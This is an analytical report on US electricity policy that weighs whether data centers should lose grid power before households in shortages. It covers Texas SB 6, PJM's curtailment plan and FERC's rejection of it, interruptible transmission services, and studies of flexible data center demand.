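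Another condition of the order excludes the data center's demand from the calculation of two electric cooperatives' load-shedding shares. Otherwise, the new 260 MW customer could have increased the amount of power the cooperatives had to cut from everyone else.

Chris Talley of GridTracker said co-location in Texas now "essentially requires full backup capacity", or enough to run a data center off the grid for a meaningful time. Talley called this an untested assumption. Amazon and Vistra's application to build a data center campus beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant may be the next test. The owners and the commission must revisit the Goodnight conditions within three to five years.

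### Hospitals, older sites and factories

Cutting power to a data center can endanger people elsewhere, because it may store a hospital's records or run software for emergency calls. Texas exempts critical industrial customers, which Inside Climate News describes as those whose loss of power would create a dangerous or life-threatening condition *at their site*. By that description, a data center whose failure endangers patients elsewhere would probably not qualify. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, has raised this concern about sites that serve health care, emergency services, security and banking.

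Anyone who wants to cut data centers first because outages endanger people should also want to protect these services. But exempting a whole 200 MW campus for a few critical servers would go too far. A rule could instead exempt only the demand that supports the critical service, or require the operator to keep that service on tested backup power. Either approach requires knowing what the computers do, and the regulator may be dealing with a site's owner while a tenant runs the machines. *Texas Senate Bill 6* (Van Winkle, 2025) notes this difficulty from the commission's early work on the law.

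The Texas load-shedding clause covers a data center that connected in January 2026 but not an identical one that connected in December 2025, even though both take the same power from a neighborhood in a shortage. The best defense of the cutoff is that developers who connect under the new rules have fair warning, so they can install generators and write the risk into their contracts. Crusoe, however, complained about S.B. 6's approval process, arguing that the state had changed the terms after developers had committed billions.

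An older site may come under the backup generation order if it expands. The March draft covered sites that grew to 75 MW for the first time and sites already that large that added another 75 MW, so a 300 MW data center could have added 50 MW without triggering the new standards. The cutoff also does little to direct cuts at the customers responsible for higher peak demand, because a new suburb full of air conditioners adds to it too.

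Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* interprets the load-shedding clause as covering all non-critical customers that connect at transmission voltage after 2025. So a new 100 MW steel mill is treated the same as a new 100 MW data center, even if the mill has no generators and has to stop work. The backup generation order would not apply to that mill.

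Treating data centers like other businesses is easier to defend as fair than as a way to limit losses. If data centers should lose grid power first because they can run on their own power, the rule should depend on backup generation, not the type of business. Texas Policy Research makes a related argument for technology-neutral rules, warning that special rules for data centers could become templates for regulating other industries.

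### Which Texas rules are final

The commission adopted its co-location rule on March 26, 2026, according to McGinnis Lochridge's *Regulatory Considerations for Large Loads Co-Locating with Natural Gas Generation*. The commission has also adopted a rule on which proposed large loads ERCOT should include in its forecasts.

The Texas PUC adopted a softened version of its proposed connection standards on September 18. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that the commission had dropped a nonrefundable connection fee and given sites more time to start drawing power. The March draft had set the fee at $50,000 per MW, or $5 million for a 100 MW data center.

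Other parts have moved more slowly. The commission expected to finish its rules on transmission costs in December 2026. Perkins Coie's *SB 6 Implementation Shaping Data Center Future in Texas*, written in 2025, forecast that the rule for the voluntary program would come late in 2026. Commission staff had not decided by October 2025 whether the load-shedding clause needed a separate rule.

S.B. 6 gives ERCOT and the utilities ways to reduce certain large customers' demand, but only some of these take effect before neighborhoods lose power. The law does not give households general priority over data centers, although *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) lists rules "ensuring power is prioritized for Texas families and communities".

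ERCOT does not appear to have used the new curtailment powers yet. In June 2026 it was still developing the software to send the instructions, and it planned to start with co-located data centers and add sites with backup generation later. The load-shedding clause covers only recent connections, so it applies to few sites at first. In August, Abbott ordered a pause on new data center connections during an audit that ERCOT hoped to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). The pause also delays sites that the clause would cover.

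### Similar rules outside Texas

Perkins Coie expects more states to follow Texas, but its main example is the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator that has created a faster way for very large customers to connect. Kavulla suggested that states in PJM's territory could offer new data centers a quicker connection if they agreed to take part in demand response. The offer would not affect existing data centers.

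The 2026 federal emergency orders cover existing sites, but they are temporary. PJM had proposed a lasting curtailment plan, but it was rejected.

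## The case for equal service, and the rejection of PJM's curtailment plan

Supporters of equal service think a utility should not rank its customers by what they use electricity for. They think a data center that pays for firm service should get the same supply as a factory or an office tower. When a region runs short, they want the people in charge to find more power instead of choosing who goes without. PJM challenged this view in August 2026, when it asked FERC to approve a plan to curtail some new data centers before calling on paid demand response. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9.

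### Similar customers, similar service

Most customers cannot switch to another set of wires, so the law limits how a utility may treat them. The Federal Power Act requires the terms of wholesale power and interstate transmission to be just and reasonable and forbids undue discrimination. States generally hold utilities to a similar duty toward retail customers. Dominion cited that duty in its reply about curtailing data centers.

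Federal officials have applied the same principle to connecting data centers. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider standard rules for large loads. The commission agreed in April 2026 that such customers should be able to connect in a "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory manner", a phrase it repeated in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). Wright and FERC were not discussing who should lose power in an emergency, but a customer that joins the grid on equal terms has some reason to expect equal treatment afterwards.

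Treating customers differently is lawful unless it is "undue", meaning that there isn't a good enough reason for it. Utilities have always put customers into classes with different rates, and some factories pay less because they accept interruptions. Supporters of equal service doubt that a new data center differs from other customers in a way that matters during a shortage. New suburbs also add to peak demand, and nobody proposes cutting their power first because they were built after the power plants. That comparison is a good answer to the claim that newcomers should lose power because they caused the shortage, but it doesn't address the claim that an outage is more dangerous in a house than in a data center.

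Equal-service supporters also argue that curtailment leaves the shortage in place. PJM buys capacity in auctions before each delivery year, which runs from June to May. It fell 6,623 MW short of its reliability requirement for 2027/28 and 6,831 MW short for 2028/29. A curtailment order moves the shortage from one group of customers to another for an evening, and the region is just as short the next evening. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026) makes this case in an investment newsletter that also recommends a stock. Power plant owners have an interest in the argument because they earn more when a region buys more supply.

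The argument is stronger against permanent curtailment than against curtailment in the summer of 2027, because few developers can finish a large power plant by then. It also leaves open who must provide the new supply. PJM's independent market monitor had filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM could refuse large loads. FERC denied it in March 2026 and found that PJM must identify shortfalls but does not have to solve them, RTO Insider reported. PJM can therefore connect a data center without breaking any rule, even if it knows it lacks the capacity to serve everyone reliably.

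### Data centers as critical infrastructure

Some officials make a stronger claim, that data centers are strategic assets a country should protect. In September 2024 the UK government designated them as critical national infrastructure, a status its energy and water systems already had. The government promised a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats and help operators through serious incidents such as cyberattacks and outages. The designation did not itself promise data centers electricity ahead of homes.

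In the United States, the claim is usually about competition in AI. When the White House expanded its Ratepayer Protection Pledge in July 2026, it announced that the pledge "Secures American AI Dominance". The signers, which include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promise to build, bring or buy the generation they need and to pay its full cost. The White House is thus treating data centers as a national priority and also expecting these companies to bring their own power.

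The strategic argument supports giving data centers priority, not equal service. If they are as important as water systems, they should be exempt from rotating outages while households take their turn. The argument also treats critical services the same as work such as training a model, which could finish a day later. And if the computing is vital, its owner has more reason than anyone to install backup generation, which would also let the site leave the grid in an emergency. The UK designation is good evidence that governments worry about losing data centers, but it doesn't establish which customers a grid operator should cut on a hot evening.

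### Which data centers PJM's plan covered

PJM called its plan Interim Resource Adequacy Service; an earlier version was called "connect and manage." A data center could join the grid before there was enough generation to serve it, and in return it would come off the grid early in a shortage. On June 30, 2026, PJM's members voted on 11 versions, and none won two-thirds support, but the board filed its own version on August 13. Patel (2026), in *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*, describes it as part of a package that also included a backstop purchase of capacity and faster connections.

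PJM (2026) defined a large load as one with a peak of at least 50 MW at a single site. Affiliated buildings within a mile counted as one site, which made it harder for a developer to stay under the threshold by splitting a campus. The plan applied only to demand that entered service after June 1, 2027, including growth at older sites. If a 30 MW site grew to 60 MW, the added 30 MW would count as new.

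A new large load could face cuts only if it had not brought enough new capacity of its own and the region was short for that year. After the last auction before the year began, PJM would compare the capacity it had bought with its reliability requirement. The reductions needed would equal the smaller of the shortfall and the total uncovered new load, meaning new load not matched by capacity it had brought. PJM would divide that amount among utilities in proportion to the uncovered new load in their areas.

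Suppose the region is 1,000 MW short and has 2,000 MW of uncovered new load, of which 800 MW is in Dominion's area. Dominion has 40% of the uncovered load, so its share would be 400 MW, ignoring PJM's adjustments for how reliable each resource is. If the region were 6,000 MW short, all 2,000 MW would be liable, and PJM would have to find the other 4,000 MW elsewhere.

The plan would have offered little help in its first summer, because none of the data center demand already on PJM's grid would have counted as new. It had no end date, but after three years in a row without a shortfall it would have become dormant, and the data centers it covered would have become ordinary customers. If a shortage returned later, the plan would have applied only to sites that connected after that.

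### The place in the emergency sequence

PJM would have used the new step during a level 1 alert, when it feared that the supply from its market could not maintain reserves or keep flows on major transmission lines within safe limits. It would first have cut exports and transmission service that it had not guaranteed. Then it would have called for reductions from the new data centers, and only after that from customers in its paid demand response program.

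As in ordinary load shedding, PJM would have told each utility how many megawatts to cut and let it choose the customers, following plans that its state had approved. PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026), an outline the board published in July, gave the transmission owner 10 minutes to complete the reduction. Data centers could switch to backup generation "where permitted", so at level 1, a data center whose permits allowed its generators to run only from level 2 might have had to stop computing.

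Supporters of equal service have most reason to object to how early the plan would cut data centers. By mid-October 2026, PJM had called on demand response on nine days. Had the plan been in force, with uncovered new data centers in the affected areas, PJM would normally have cut them first on each of those days. PJM defended this order by arguing that if demand response were used first, it would protect data centers from cuts and so weaken their incentive to bring new supply. That is a reasonable argument about investment, but under this order PJM would have cut data centers on days when households were in no immediate danger of losing power.

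The data center industry has accepted a milder form of the idea. On June 30, Kelsey Bagot, who chairs Virginia's State Corporation Commission, and Josh Levi, who heads the Data Center Coalition, told PJM that they would draft model rules for states by February 1, 2027. Under these rules, utilities could curtail designated large customers, or require them to use backup generation, once PJM had exhausted demand response and its other resources. The industry group and PJM agreed that some large customers should leave the grid before households do, but not on how early.

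| Arrangement | Customers covered | When they leave the grid |
|---|---|---|
| PJM's August plan | Uncovered large loads new since June 1, 2027 | Before paid demand response |
| Virginia regulator and Data Center Coalition | Large commercial and industrial customers that states designate | After demand response, before rotating outages |
| 2026 federal emergency orders | Large sites with eligible backup generation | Just before level 3, or during it |

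### What data centers would have received and paid

PJM's plan included payment for the cuts. The hourly rate would have matched the rate FERC approved in June 2026 for early calls on demand response, which is half the rate for the most severe emergencies. Utilities would have paid only for reductions that customers delivered. Under the July outline, other customers in the area would have covered the payments, because the cuts protected them. Under the August filing, states would have decided who would pay and whether data centers should receive any money.

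The payment would have made households compensate data centers that, by PJM's own account, were the main cause of the shortage. The data centers would also have had reason to complain. PJM planned to add their reductions back when it calculated each area's peak demand for capacity charges, so being cut would not have lowered the capacity bill. A data center could have helped pay for capacity all year and still lost its supply before customers in the demand response program.

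### Bringing new capacity

A data center could avoid the cuts by arranging enough new capacity to cover its peak demand plus a share of reserves. New capacity could come from new power plants, upgrades that raised an existing plant's output, certain retired plants that reopened, or new demand response. Delaying a plant's retirement did not count, because it would only have kept existing supply. The new resource had to take part in PJM's auctions for 10 years and accept whatever price they set.

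PJM did not require the new capacity to be near the data center. A data center in northern Virginia could have qualified for its exemption with a plant in Illinois, even though congested lines would have kept much of that power out on a day like July 2. PJM replied that its transmission planning would keep power deliverable across the region, and it left states free to add local requirements. That assurance is hard to reconcile with the congestion on July 2, at least until new lines are in service.

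The data center would also have kept its exemption if the new plant broke down in an emergency, although the plant's owner would still have faced PJM's usual penalties. If the plant opened late, the data center could have had its power cut until then.

The last part of the plan would have changed the capacity auctions. PJM buys capacity according to a demand curve, which sets how much it will buy at each price and rises with its demand forecast. Starting with the 2029/30 auction, PJM wanted to leave growth in new large loads out of the curve until those loads brought supply. Data centers that had not arranged supply would then not have raised capacity prices for other customers.

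An equal-service supporter would reply that this makes the shortage harder to end. If PJM stops buying capacity for a group of customers, it will not have enough to serve them, and it can then cite that shortfall as the reason for cutting their power. The plan would have worked only if the threat of cuts pushed data centers to sign contracts for new supply. PJM thought it would, and said that data center companies had asked for clear rules before finalizing such contracts, but no one had tried the threat at this scale.

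### Why FERC said no

States, not FERC, regulate sales to the final customer. A data center that buys from Dominion is a retail customer, just like a household. Gayed quotes FERC as saying that parts of the plan "appear to place obligations directly on eligible new large loads" and would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". FERC treated these matters as the states' responsibility.

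PJM had tried to avoid this problem by sending its orders to utilities. It cited a 2004 FERC decision under which PJM determines where, when and how much demand to cut in an emergency, and the local utility carries out the cuts. It also relied on a 2016 Supreme Court ruling that let FERC regulate demand response, even though the participants are retail customers. The comparison is weak on one point, because demand response customers volunteer, while PJM's plan would have made customers liable to curtailment based on their size, start date and lack of new capacity. In its filing, PJM described the customers it expected states to choose as "New Large Loads, including data centers".

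Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC also found the plan may be discriminatory. PJM had argued that new large loads are a customer class unlike any other and could avoid the cuts by bringing supply, but FERC was not persuaded. More exactly, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, FERC found either that PJM had not shown its terms to be just and reasonable and free of undue discrimination, or that the terms appeared to fall outside FERC's authority.

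FERC ruled that PJM had failed to prove its case, not that cutting data centers before households is always discriminatory, so supporters of equal service won only a partial victory. Earlier in 2026, FERC had let PJM curtail certain new transmission services before calling on demand response. Customers who choose those services accept interruptions and do not pay capacity charges. FERC has also approved a service in the Southwest Power Pool that lets large loads connect early and take interruptible supply until enough generation or transmission is in place.

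The difference seems to be consent. A customer may choose cheaper or faster service in exchange for being curtailed first, but PJM had not justified imposing that condition on every large new customer without its own supply. This reading fits the decisions, though FERC has not stated it as a general rule.

### What survived the order

FERC accepted the 50 MW definition of a large load and the registry of such customers, effective October 12. PJM had made this easier by telling the commission it could approve parts of the plan separately. The registry will record each site's location, demand, start date and backup generation. A utility would need this information to curtail data centers in an orderly way, so the accepted parts of the plan may help states adopt the kind of curtailment that FERC rejected.

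PJM may file a new plan. FERC's decision does not settle whether a narrower version could pass, such as one that let states decide which customers to curtail and what exemptions to allow. For now, the rejection leaves the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). *What the midterms mean for data center developers in PJM* (Allsup, 2026) reports that governors and legislators elected in November will help write the rules.

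Commissioner David Rosner agreed with the result and wrote separately. In an earlier PJM case, he had called state commissioners, governors' offices and legislatures "necessary partners" in building infrastructure fast enough to keep up with demand. PJM had already made its main reply to the jurisdictional objection in its filing, which called the plan "cooperative federalism" and offered to help states write their own curtailment rules. That offer is still useful after the rejection because a state can adopt much the same order of cuts under its own law. But PJM's grid crosses state lines, so data centers in one state can contribute to a shortage in another.

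### Buying more supply

PJM's main attempt to increase supply is a one-time auction for new capacity, the Reliability Backstop Procurement, whose design it filed on July 31, 2026. PJM based the target on the 6,831 MW shortfall in the 2028/29 auction, with deductions for new capacity that already serves new demand and for utilities that arrange their own supply and opt out. Winners would get longer contracts than the regular auction offers, which matters to developers who have to borrow for plants that take years to build.

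The backstop would also pay more, with an average price of up to $555 per megawatt-day, compared with the $325 cap in the latest regular auction. At $555, each megawatt would cost about $203,000 a year, or roughly $1.4 billion a year if PJM bought the full 6,831 MW. Gayed sees the gap as proof that the regular cap has been holding back construction. Low prices probably help explain why only 525 MW of new plants and upgrades cleared that auction, but slow permits, scarce equipment and long waits to connect would hold back builders at a higher price too.

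FERC accepted the backstop on September 29 but suspended it for five months, until February 28, 2027. According to Gayed, FERC found the core design and the price cap reasonable. It ordered a hearing by written submissions on who should pay, how much collateral electricity suppliers must post, and exit terms for transmission owners. It also encouraged PJM to skip the hearing by filing a better proposal. PJM had planned to start taking offers on September 30 and had to delay. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

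The legal limit that affects the curtailment plan also affects the dispute over who pays. PJM's board wanted to consider charging suppliers in areas where new demand had caused a shortage. But those suppliers also serve households, and only a state can decide whether a utility passes the cost to its data centers or spreads it across every bill. PJM acknowledged that the plan's success depends on states protecting retail customers from such cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). The question of collateral involves a related risk. If a supplier commits to years of payments for a data center that never opens, someone still has to pay for the power plant.

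PJM has since revised the plan. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) cites analysts who think the purchase could be as small as 630 MW because utilities have lowered their forecasts of large loads. A purchase of that size would cost about $130 million a year at the price cap.

Private contracts are another way to add supply. On October 6, Google agreed to buy the output of 890 MW of upgrades at 11 of Constellation's nuclear units for 20 years. Gayed presents the deal as evidence that companies will add supply without a threat of curtailment. The evidence is weak, because Google signed three days before FERC rejected PJM's plan, and upgrades of this kind were among the resources that could have earned a data center an exemption. The timing also limits how much the deal can ease the shortage, since the first upgrade should arrive by 2028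 and the last by the end of 2032. All 890 MW equal about 13% of the 2028/29 shortfall.

### The June orders and the November filings

FERC had begun a wider effort to change the rules before PJM filed its curtailment plan. On June 18, 2026, it ordered six grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or explain how they would fix them. In PJM's case, it found that the existing transmission rules appeared unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. PJM and its transmission owners had 60 days to respond on four matters:

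- how a large load applies for service, how PJM studies the request, and what the customer must do once connected
- what grid upgrades for large loads cost, and a standard agreement to keep those costs from shifting to others
- new services for flexible customers that are willing and able to limit their use of the grid
- terms for power plants that serve large loads nearby or on the same site

FERC also gave PJM 30 days to report on how it would secure enough generation for existing and new large loads. FERC claimed no new authority over how large loads connect, and Swett said the orders did not intrude on states' power over retail sales, according to White & Case. The October rejection is consistent with that position. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, judged that FERC had stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted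 but put the operators on a "short leash". Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, reports that Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, and called this "a statement of duty", not a threat.

In Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026), consumer advocates from five states object that FERC's PJM order omits what they consider the most important issue, which is who pays for network upgrades, the lines and substations that the wider grid needs when a large customer connects. Their objection has some merit. A standard agreement can make a data center pay what it owes, but someone must first decide its share of the cost of a shared transmission line.

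The grid operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. A joint review could show where a new plant and a new data center would need fewer upgrades together than apart. Other operators focused on flexible demand, cost transparency and rules for customers that bring their own capacity. FERC will therefore have to consider rules for these customers again, a few weeks after it rejected PJM's version.

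## The case for paying data centers to reduce demand

Supporters of voluntary flexibility want data centers to agree in advance to use less grid power in the few hours when supply is short. In return, a data center would get money, a lower bill or an earlier connection. Nobody has to rank a household above a data center, because the data center has agreed to the interruptions. In June 2026, FERC set terms for interruptible services that customers can choose, but in October it rejected PJM's mandatory curtailment plan.

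Planners size a grid for its highest demand, which some grids reach less than once a year. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, found that average demand across 22 US grid areas was 53% of the peak. Customers pay for power plants and lines even when that equipment is not fully used. A new data center could share those costs without adding to them if it drew no power from the grid at the peak.

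The same reasoning applies to connecting new data centers. A utility usually assumes that a new firm customer will draw full power in the worst hour of the year, so it often needs new lines or transformers before it can connect the customer. Some utilities report waits of 7 to 10 years. If the data center can reduce its demand in that hour, the utility may be able to connect it before finishing the upgrades, or skip some of them.

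### How much new demand could fit

Norris and colleagues estimated how much new demand the existing system could serve if the new customers accepted some curtailment. They collected hourly demand data from 2016 to 2024 for areas that make up 95% of US peak demand. In each area, they treated the highest summer and winter peaks of those years as the most the grid could supply. They then added a constant block of new demand to every hour and counted anything above the limit as curtailment. They adjusted the size of the block until average annual curtailment equaled a chosen share of the energy the new customers could use in a year.

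| Share of yearly energy curtailed | New demand that fits | Hours a year with some curtailment | Average length of an event | Same energy as full-shutdown hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours | 22 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours | 44 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours | 88 |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours | 438 |

At the 0.5% rate, the total includes about 18 GW in PJM and 10 GW in Texas.

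A data center can save 0.5% of its annual energy use in fewer hours if it makes deeper cuts. A 100 MW site that runs constantly uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, so it could save 0.5%, or 4,380 megawatt-hours, by shutting down for about 44 hours or running at half power for about 88. The cuts in the Duke results are usually shallower and are spread over 177 hours. They average about 25 MW for a 100 MW site, although about 22 of those hours require a cut of more than half. T&D World, a trade magazine, described the 0.5% case as roughly two hours a year, but two hours is the average length of a single event.

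### What the Duke estimate leaves out

Norris and colleagues call their result a first-order estimate and warn that it does not mean the country can do without new power plants and lines. They did not model transmission. A data center in northern Virginia could overload the lines into the area even when PJM's total demand is below its past peak. Such congestion kept spare power from reaching Virginia on July 2, 2026.

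The method also compares demand with past demand, not with the supply available on the day. This matters most in spring and fall, because the study uses the summer peak as the limit for most months. PJM expected a peak of about 104,000 MW on October 13, 2026. Adding the study's 18,000 MW would make it 122,000 MW, far below a summer peak, so the method would count no curtailment. Yet PJM had to call on demand response that week, with many plants out for maintenance.

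The averages also hide long events. On July 2, some of PJM's demand response customers had to reduce demand for more than seven hours, and PJM called on them again the next day. Averaging over nine years makes the hottest and coldest years look milder than they were. A company that agrees to average curtailment of 0.5% could therefore face much of it in one bad summer, with long cuts on several days in a row.

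Norris and colleagues note that their figures could also be too low, because grids plan for reserves above their highest past peak. This argument is weaker in PJM, where the last two capacity auctions fell short of the reserve target. The study is good evidence that the grid has room for new demand in most hours, but much weaker evidence of how many data centers a utility can connect in a particular place.

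### Why the value depends on the grid

Khanal, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Shift or curtail?*, asked what flexible data centers would save in PJM and South Korea. They used a model that finds the cheapest combination of power plants, batteries and transmission lines for a future year. Their main case divides data center demand into three tiers:

- 30% is firm, so the grid must always serve it.
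- 50% is shiftable, meaning that the work can wait up to a day or move to another site.
- 20% is interruptible, meaning that a site can quickly reduce its grid demand by pausing work or running its own generators, up to 5% of that tier's yearly energy.

This mix lowers the cost of PJM's power system by 0.8% in 2028 and by 6.0%, or $3.6 billion a year, in 2038, compared with a case in which all data center demand is firm. In South Korea, the savings are 0.2% and 2.5%.

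About two thirds of the 2038 savings in both places come from needing less capacity. Ten modeled hours, all between 5 and 11 p.m. on three summer days, determine how much capacity PJM needs. Reducing demand in those hours means PJM doesn't have to build 44 GW of gas plants. In South Korea, reducing demand replaces about 6 GW of batteries. The type of capacity avoided differs largely because the two places count batteries differently. PJM counts a four-hour battery at 22% of its rated output, so gas is the cheaper way to meet its requirement, while South Korea counts the battery in full.

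Data centers can move work to another region when one part of a grid is short of power. In the PJM model, they move about four times as much energy use between places as they delay, mainly out of Virginia and Illinois and into Ohio and Pennsylvania. Nearly all the savings from moving it come from avoiding state renewable energy requirements, which Khanal and colleagues describe as largely a transfer of money, not a saving for society. They conclude that paying the same amount for every flexible megawatt would be a poor design, and that capacity payments should depend on what a data center delivers in the hours of greatest stress.

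The small saving for 2028 may understate how much PJM needs flexibility now. In the model, developers can finish about 21 GW of solar and wind projects by then, and little new firm capacity is needed. But PJM's actual auction for 2028/29 fell well short of the capacity PJM needed.

The 2038 figure has the opposite problem, because it assumes that operators know the stressful hours in advance and that data centers always deliver the promised reduction, which PJM's demand response customers did not do in summer 2025. Flexible data centers also raise PJM's carbon emissions in 2038 by 33%, because old coal plants run more when developers build fewer gas plants. That result depends on the coal plants staying open and on PJM having no carbon limit.

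### Contracts already in use

Utilities offered interruptible service long before the AI boom. Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison, two large California utilities, run programs that limit interruptions to 180 hours a year or 10 events a month. Norris and colleagues cite these limits as support for the curtailment rates they chose, and 177 hours would just fit within the annual limit. But at an average of 2.1 hours per event, 177 hours would take about 84 events. If they all fell within four hot months, the data center would face 21 a month, about twice the monthly limit.

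Pacific Gas and Electric has a pilot program, Flex Connect, that gives large customers a quicker connection if they reduce demand when the local system is constrained.

Google's data centers have put off non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the US Southeast, Europe and Taiwan. In August 2025, the company announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce machine learning work when the grid is under stress. The announcement did not include a price, a notice period or a yearly limit on hours, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much help the utilities bought.

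Bitcoin miners have gone further. Norris and colleagues report that one mining company in Texas earned more in a month from demand response than from mining, and at times cut its demand by 95%. But a miner can stop and restart with little harm to anyone else, whereas stopping a data center that runs software for other companies disrupts those companies.

### PJM's new interruptible services

FERC has ordered PJM to offer three new transmission services for customers that can limit how much power they take from the grid. It first required them in December 2025 for data centers and factories that share a connection with a power plant. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), issued on June 18, extended them to customers with their own generation on site and settled many of the terms.

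| Service | What the customer gets | Transmission rate | When PJM curtails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim network service | Non-firm supply until grid upgrades are finished, then firm service | Same as ordinary firm service | Before paid demand response |
| Firm contract demand | Firm supply up to a chosen number of megawatts | Based on the ordinary firm rate | Alongside other firm customers |
| Non-firm contract demand | Supply when the transmission system has room | Below the firm rate | Before paid demand response |

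PJM does not buy capacity for customers on either non-firm service, and customers on the interim service pay no capacity charges. At the 2028/29 auction price of $325 per megawatt-day, this would save a 100 MW site about $11.9 million a year, before PJM's adjustments for reserves.

In exchange, the data center takes on a risk that is hard to measure. FERC let PJM leave the exact trigger and procedures for curtailment to its manuals and to agreements with individual customers. PJM said it must be able to cut non-firm contract demand with little or no notice. During a curtailment, a customer on the interim service cannot get power from the plant next door if that plant has sold its capacity to PJM, because PJM needs the plant for everyone else.

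The penalties are fairly strict. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) explains that a customer loses the new services after failing twice to follow PJM's instructions, though PJM had wanted to remove customers after one failure. A customer that takes more power than it has reserved pays twice the firm rate. FERC doubted that penalties alone would work, so customers must also install equipment that limits what they draw. To stop companies from choosing firm service only when they expect a shortage, a customer on firm contract demand must give 42 months' notice to end it and cannot switch to the non-firm version for five years.

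A data center may still be unable to get these services. FERC requires PJM to offer them, but does not require local utilities to pass them on to retail customers. PJM also wanted to wait until June 2029 to start offering them, partly so it could rewrite its software. Constellation, which owns power plants, objected that PJM had planned to begin its mandatory curtailment plan in 2027 and should not need so much longer for a voluntary one. FERC found PJM's date poorly supported and told it to consider an earlier one. PJM's filing of November 16 would create further transmission services for large customers, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026).

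### Whether companies would accept the terms

AI companies spend heavily on computers and lose money when the computers sit idle, so some may refuse any payment a grid could reasonably offer. The capacity charges allow a rough estimate of the price. If a 100 MW site saves $11.9 million a year by giving up 4,380 megawatt-hours, it saves about $2,700 per megawatt-hour. If PJM curtails it completely for 180 hours, the figure drops to about $660. A company whose computing is worth more than that per megawatt-hour would refuse, unless it also gained something else.

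The obvious incentive to add to payments is an earlier grid connection. A data center that opens two years early gains two years of revenue, which could easily outweigh a few days of lost computing. This incentive works only for sites still waiting to connect, because an existing data center with firm service already has its connection. Data centers are still a small share of PJM's demand response customers.

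How much demand data centers can shift also depends on the type of work they do. Norris and colleagues cite an estimate that training accounts for 30% of an AI model's yearly energy footprint and answering users' requests for 60%. Companies can often delay training by a few hours, but they usually can't keep users waiting that long. If companies devote more of their computers to answering requests, Khanal and colleagues' assumption that half of demand is shiftable may be too high.

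Backup generators make the objection less serious. A data center that switches to its own generators keeps its computers running, so the payment only has to cover fuel, wear and the risk of a failure.

### Paying for cuts that would have happened anyway

Demand response programs often pay for the difference between what a customer used and an estimate of what it would otherwise have used. That estimate can be wrong. Suppose a 100 MW data center has already planned maintenance that will reduce its demand to 80 MW. If the grid operator assumes the data center would have used 100 MW and pays it to drop to 50 MW, the operator pays for a 50 MW reduction but gets only 30 MW of extra reduction, and other customers cover the cost of the remaining 20 MW.

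This could be a bigger problem with data centers than with factories, because a company with many sites can move work between them for its own reasons and then claim credit for the drop in demand. The voluntary program in Texas's Senate Bill 6 limits the problem by excluding customers that already respond to wholesale prices.

Under firm contract demand, a data center agrees to a fixed maximum, so PJM doesn't have to estimate what the site might have used. It needs only a meter and equipment that keeps the site below its limit. But Judy Chang, a FERC commissioner who supported the June order, worried that sites taking little or no transmission service might contribute too little to the cost of the grid, leaving other customers to pay more, Troutman Energy Report says.

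### When shortages last longer

Voluntary flexibility works best when shortages are brief and rare, and saves much less when they last for months. When Khanal and colleagues spread the stress in PJM from 10 modeled hours to 100, which represent about 2,500 hours of the year, the 2038 saving fell from 6.0% to 2.5%. Data centers had to catch up on delayed work within a day, and their yearly allowance of interruptions was too small to cover all the stressful hours. With 25 stressful hours, the saving was still 5.9%.

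PJM's independent market monitor made a similar objection to non-firm contract demand. The monitor argued that if many data centers chose the service, it would often be unavailable and would become meaningless. FERC replied that frequent curtailment is a feature of non-firm service and that customers who dislike it can ask for firm service. That answers the legal complaint, but the bargain could still fail. As more data centers sign up, PJM has to curtail each of them more often, which gives them more reason to want firm service instead.

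A company cannot easily refuse an order to cut demand while it is on one of the new services, because the control equipment limits how much power it can draw. But it can decline to renew a voluntary contract after a bad summer. The interim service ends when the grid upgrades are finished, and the data center then automatically becomes a firm customer. PJM had wanted a temporary service that could continue until it had enough generation, but FERC tied the end date to the transmission upgrades. A data center could therefore connect early by agreeing to be flexible, then gain the same claim to power as everyone else while PJM was still short of power plants.

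## The case for refusing new data centers where supply is short

Some residents, campaigners and regulators think a region should decide whether it can supply a data center before connecting it. Once the site is open, governments are reluctant to switch it off because its owner has spent heavily and other businesses rely on its computers. In their view, curtailment rules and flexible contracts come too late, because they manage a shortage that officials could have avoided.

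US rules partly support this argument. The load-shedding clause in Texas and PJM's rejected plan did not apply to existing data centers. But the federal emergency orders of 2026 did, so governments are sometimes willing to move existing sites off the grid.

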